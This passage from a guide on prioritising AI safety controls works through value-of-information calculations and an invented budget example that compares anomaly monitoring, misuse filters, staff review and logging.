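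Many errors in AI estimates will be larger than 27% and will affect some controls more than others. The team can then use the same calculation to decide whether better information is worth buying. Suppose A is equally likely to remove 20 or 60. Both figures are below the 70 that B, C and D remove together, so a study of A would waste money because it could not change the decision. Now suppose A has a one-in-four chance of removing 100 and otherwise removes 20. Its average is still 40, so without a study the team should fund B, C and D. With perfect information, the team would switch to A a quarter of the time, and the average amount removed would rise from 70 to 77.5. Since a unit is $100,000, the team could justify spending up to $750,000 to find out how much A removes, if that money came from outside the control budget.

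### A check for any labelled list

A team that has a labelled list and little time can add five facts about each control near the top of the list, along with any prerequisites and cheap candidates from further down:

- its cost;
- a low and a high estimate of its effect, given the controls already in place;
- anything it needs in order to work;
- any existing or planned control that could fail for the same reason;
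- a date or event that should prompt a review, such as the release of a more capable model.

The team then compares the controls it would fund by label with those it would fund using these facts. In this invented example, it has $1 million and already runs one misuse filter.

| Control | Label | Cost | Yearly fall in expected loss | Needs | Shares a weakness with | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
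| Anomaly monitoring | High | $0.5 million | $1.5–3.0 million | Logging | – | When log formats change |
| Second misuse filter | High | $0.4 million | $0.5–1.0 million | – | First filter | At the next model release |
| Staff review of flagged requests | Moderate | $0.2 million | $0.5–1.5 million | – | – | In six months |
| Logging | Foundational | $0.3 million | $0.1–0.3 million | – | – | In a year |

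If the team follows the labels, it buys monitoring and the second filter for $0.9 million and can't afford anything else. The monitoring does nothing without logs, so the two controls remove $0.5–1.0 million of expected loss. If the team uses the extra facts, it buys monitoring, logging and staff review for exactly $1 million and removes $2.1–4.8 million. The low estimate for the second plan is more than twice the high estimate for the first, so the team can choose between them without narrowing any of the ranges.

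If the ranges had overlapped, the team could have looked for the estimate that determined the outcome and tried to improve it. If the range for a control against catastrophe depends mostly on an assumed maximum loss, the team should decide separately whether to require that control. If the check leaves the funded set unchanged, the labels are good enough for that budget until the first review date.
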